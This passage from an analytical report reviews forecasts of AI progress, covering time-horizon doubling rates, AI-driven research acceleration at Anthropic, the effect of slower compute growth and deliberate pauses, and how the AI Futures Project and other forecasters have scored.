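The starting value matters much more here than in the time-horizon forecasts. At a five-month doubling time, the gap between 1.04 and 4 shifts the date by two and a half years.

The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. A cruder version from the previous December projected that frontier AI revenue would grow 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion, reaching $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. With a two-year doubling time, revenue would not reach that level until about 2050.

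All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for each method and ran them through the same larger model. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift parameters. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

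Less than three months later, the forecast dates moved sharply. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration it found at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August simulations, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

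All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on its arrival before 2029. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

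This revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. The figure of 1.7 is about 2 to the power of 0.8, and raising the ends of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 to the same power gives 1.2 to 2.4. If the true figure were 1.2, the August model would have been much less wrong. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

### Slower compute and deliberate delays

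These forecasts depend on how quickly the supply of computing power grows. Parker Whitfill and colleagues found that training compute and time horizons had grown at about the same rate, three- to fourfold a year. The similar rates don't prove that one causes the other, but they suggest a simple way to test how slower compute growth would affect time horizons.

If growth in training compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the total computing power of AI chip sales is growing, and growth in time horizons slows in proportion, a 3.6-month doubling time becomes 6.3 months. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours would then take 36 months instead of 20. If algorithmic efficiency instead keeps improving threefold a year despite the slowdown in compute, the doubling time becomes 4.8 months and the same increase would take 27 months. The delay is either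 seven or 16 months, depending on whether better algorithms require more compute.

Companies can also slow down on purpose. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the company's plans a step in the right direction. But he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter.

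Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

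Both estimates assume that the model correctly describes the feedback between AI and research. The model did not predict the acceleration at Anthropic, which is a reason to doubt the estimates' precision.

### How the forecasts have scored

On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. A model released in February already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In March, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

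METR's November estimate of about 40 hours suggests that her original forecast was too low and that her correction may have been too high. The year isn't over, and METR's estimates at this length are rough. But growth from five hours to 40 in a year is three doublings, or one every four months, while her original median implied one every 5.3 months. Her original forecast was only modestly off, and the final figure will probably be close to the top of its range.

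The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, each doubling takes a third longer.

Such percentages depend on how the graders combine very different predictions. In February, averaging over individual predictions gave 75% instead of 65%. Some non-numerical predictions also failed, such as China merging its AI projects by mid-2026. Progress was behind the scenario on most measures, but by November the group estimated that AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, the measure that matters most to the scenario's later chapters, was five months ahead.

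Forecasters outside this group have more often underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions with the scores at the end of 2025.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

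The median forecast was almost exactly right for mathematics but 20 percentage points too low for cybersecurity. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a similar pattern in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. They therefore underestimated how much capability a given amount of compute would produce, and correcting only their compute forecasts would have made their benchmark forecasts worse.

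Cotra's January forecast and the August simulations by Lifland and colleagues also predicted slower progress than occurred. This record is evidence against assuming that the faster forecast must be exaggerated. But the record is short and comes from a period of unusually rapid growth, when anyone who always guessed high would have done well. It also covers benchmarks and the pace of research rather than catastrophes, so doing well on it does not show any particular skill at estimating hazards.

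### Doubling time, starting point or shape

Little of the error in the time-horizon forecasts comes from the starting horizon. Even if every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the forecast dates would move by only about four months at the latest growth rate. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025 and applies several growth rates.

| Growth in the 50% time horizon | November 2026 | November 2027 |
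|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Doubles every 7 months | 6 hours | 20 hours |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 18 hours | 115 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 39 hours | 395 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 40 hours | 2,900 hours |

A forecast based on the seven-month doubling trend was too low by a factor of almost seven compared with METR's figure of 40 hours, and one that assumed a two-year doubling time was too low by a factor of about 27. The doubling time was the main source of error in both forecasts.

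The larger error in AI 2027 was its estimate of how much AI would speed up research. The last row matches the November figure without any research speed-up, but the original model added a strong one and so predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and colleagues then weakened this effect, and they say METR's findings at Anthropic showed that the new model was too slow. They have now revised this part of the model twice, shifting the forecast by years each time, and still have few direct measurements of the effect.

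The last two rows are almost identical for November 2026, so the data so far cannot distinguish a constant doubling time of 3.6 months from one that started at 4.5 months and has been shrinking. By November 2027, the two forecasts differ by a factor of seven. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because it is so expensive to build long tasks and time people doing them. Forecasters would then lose the measurement at about the time it could distinguish the two forecasts.
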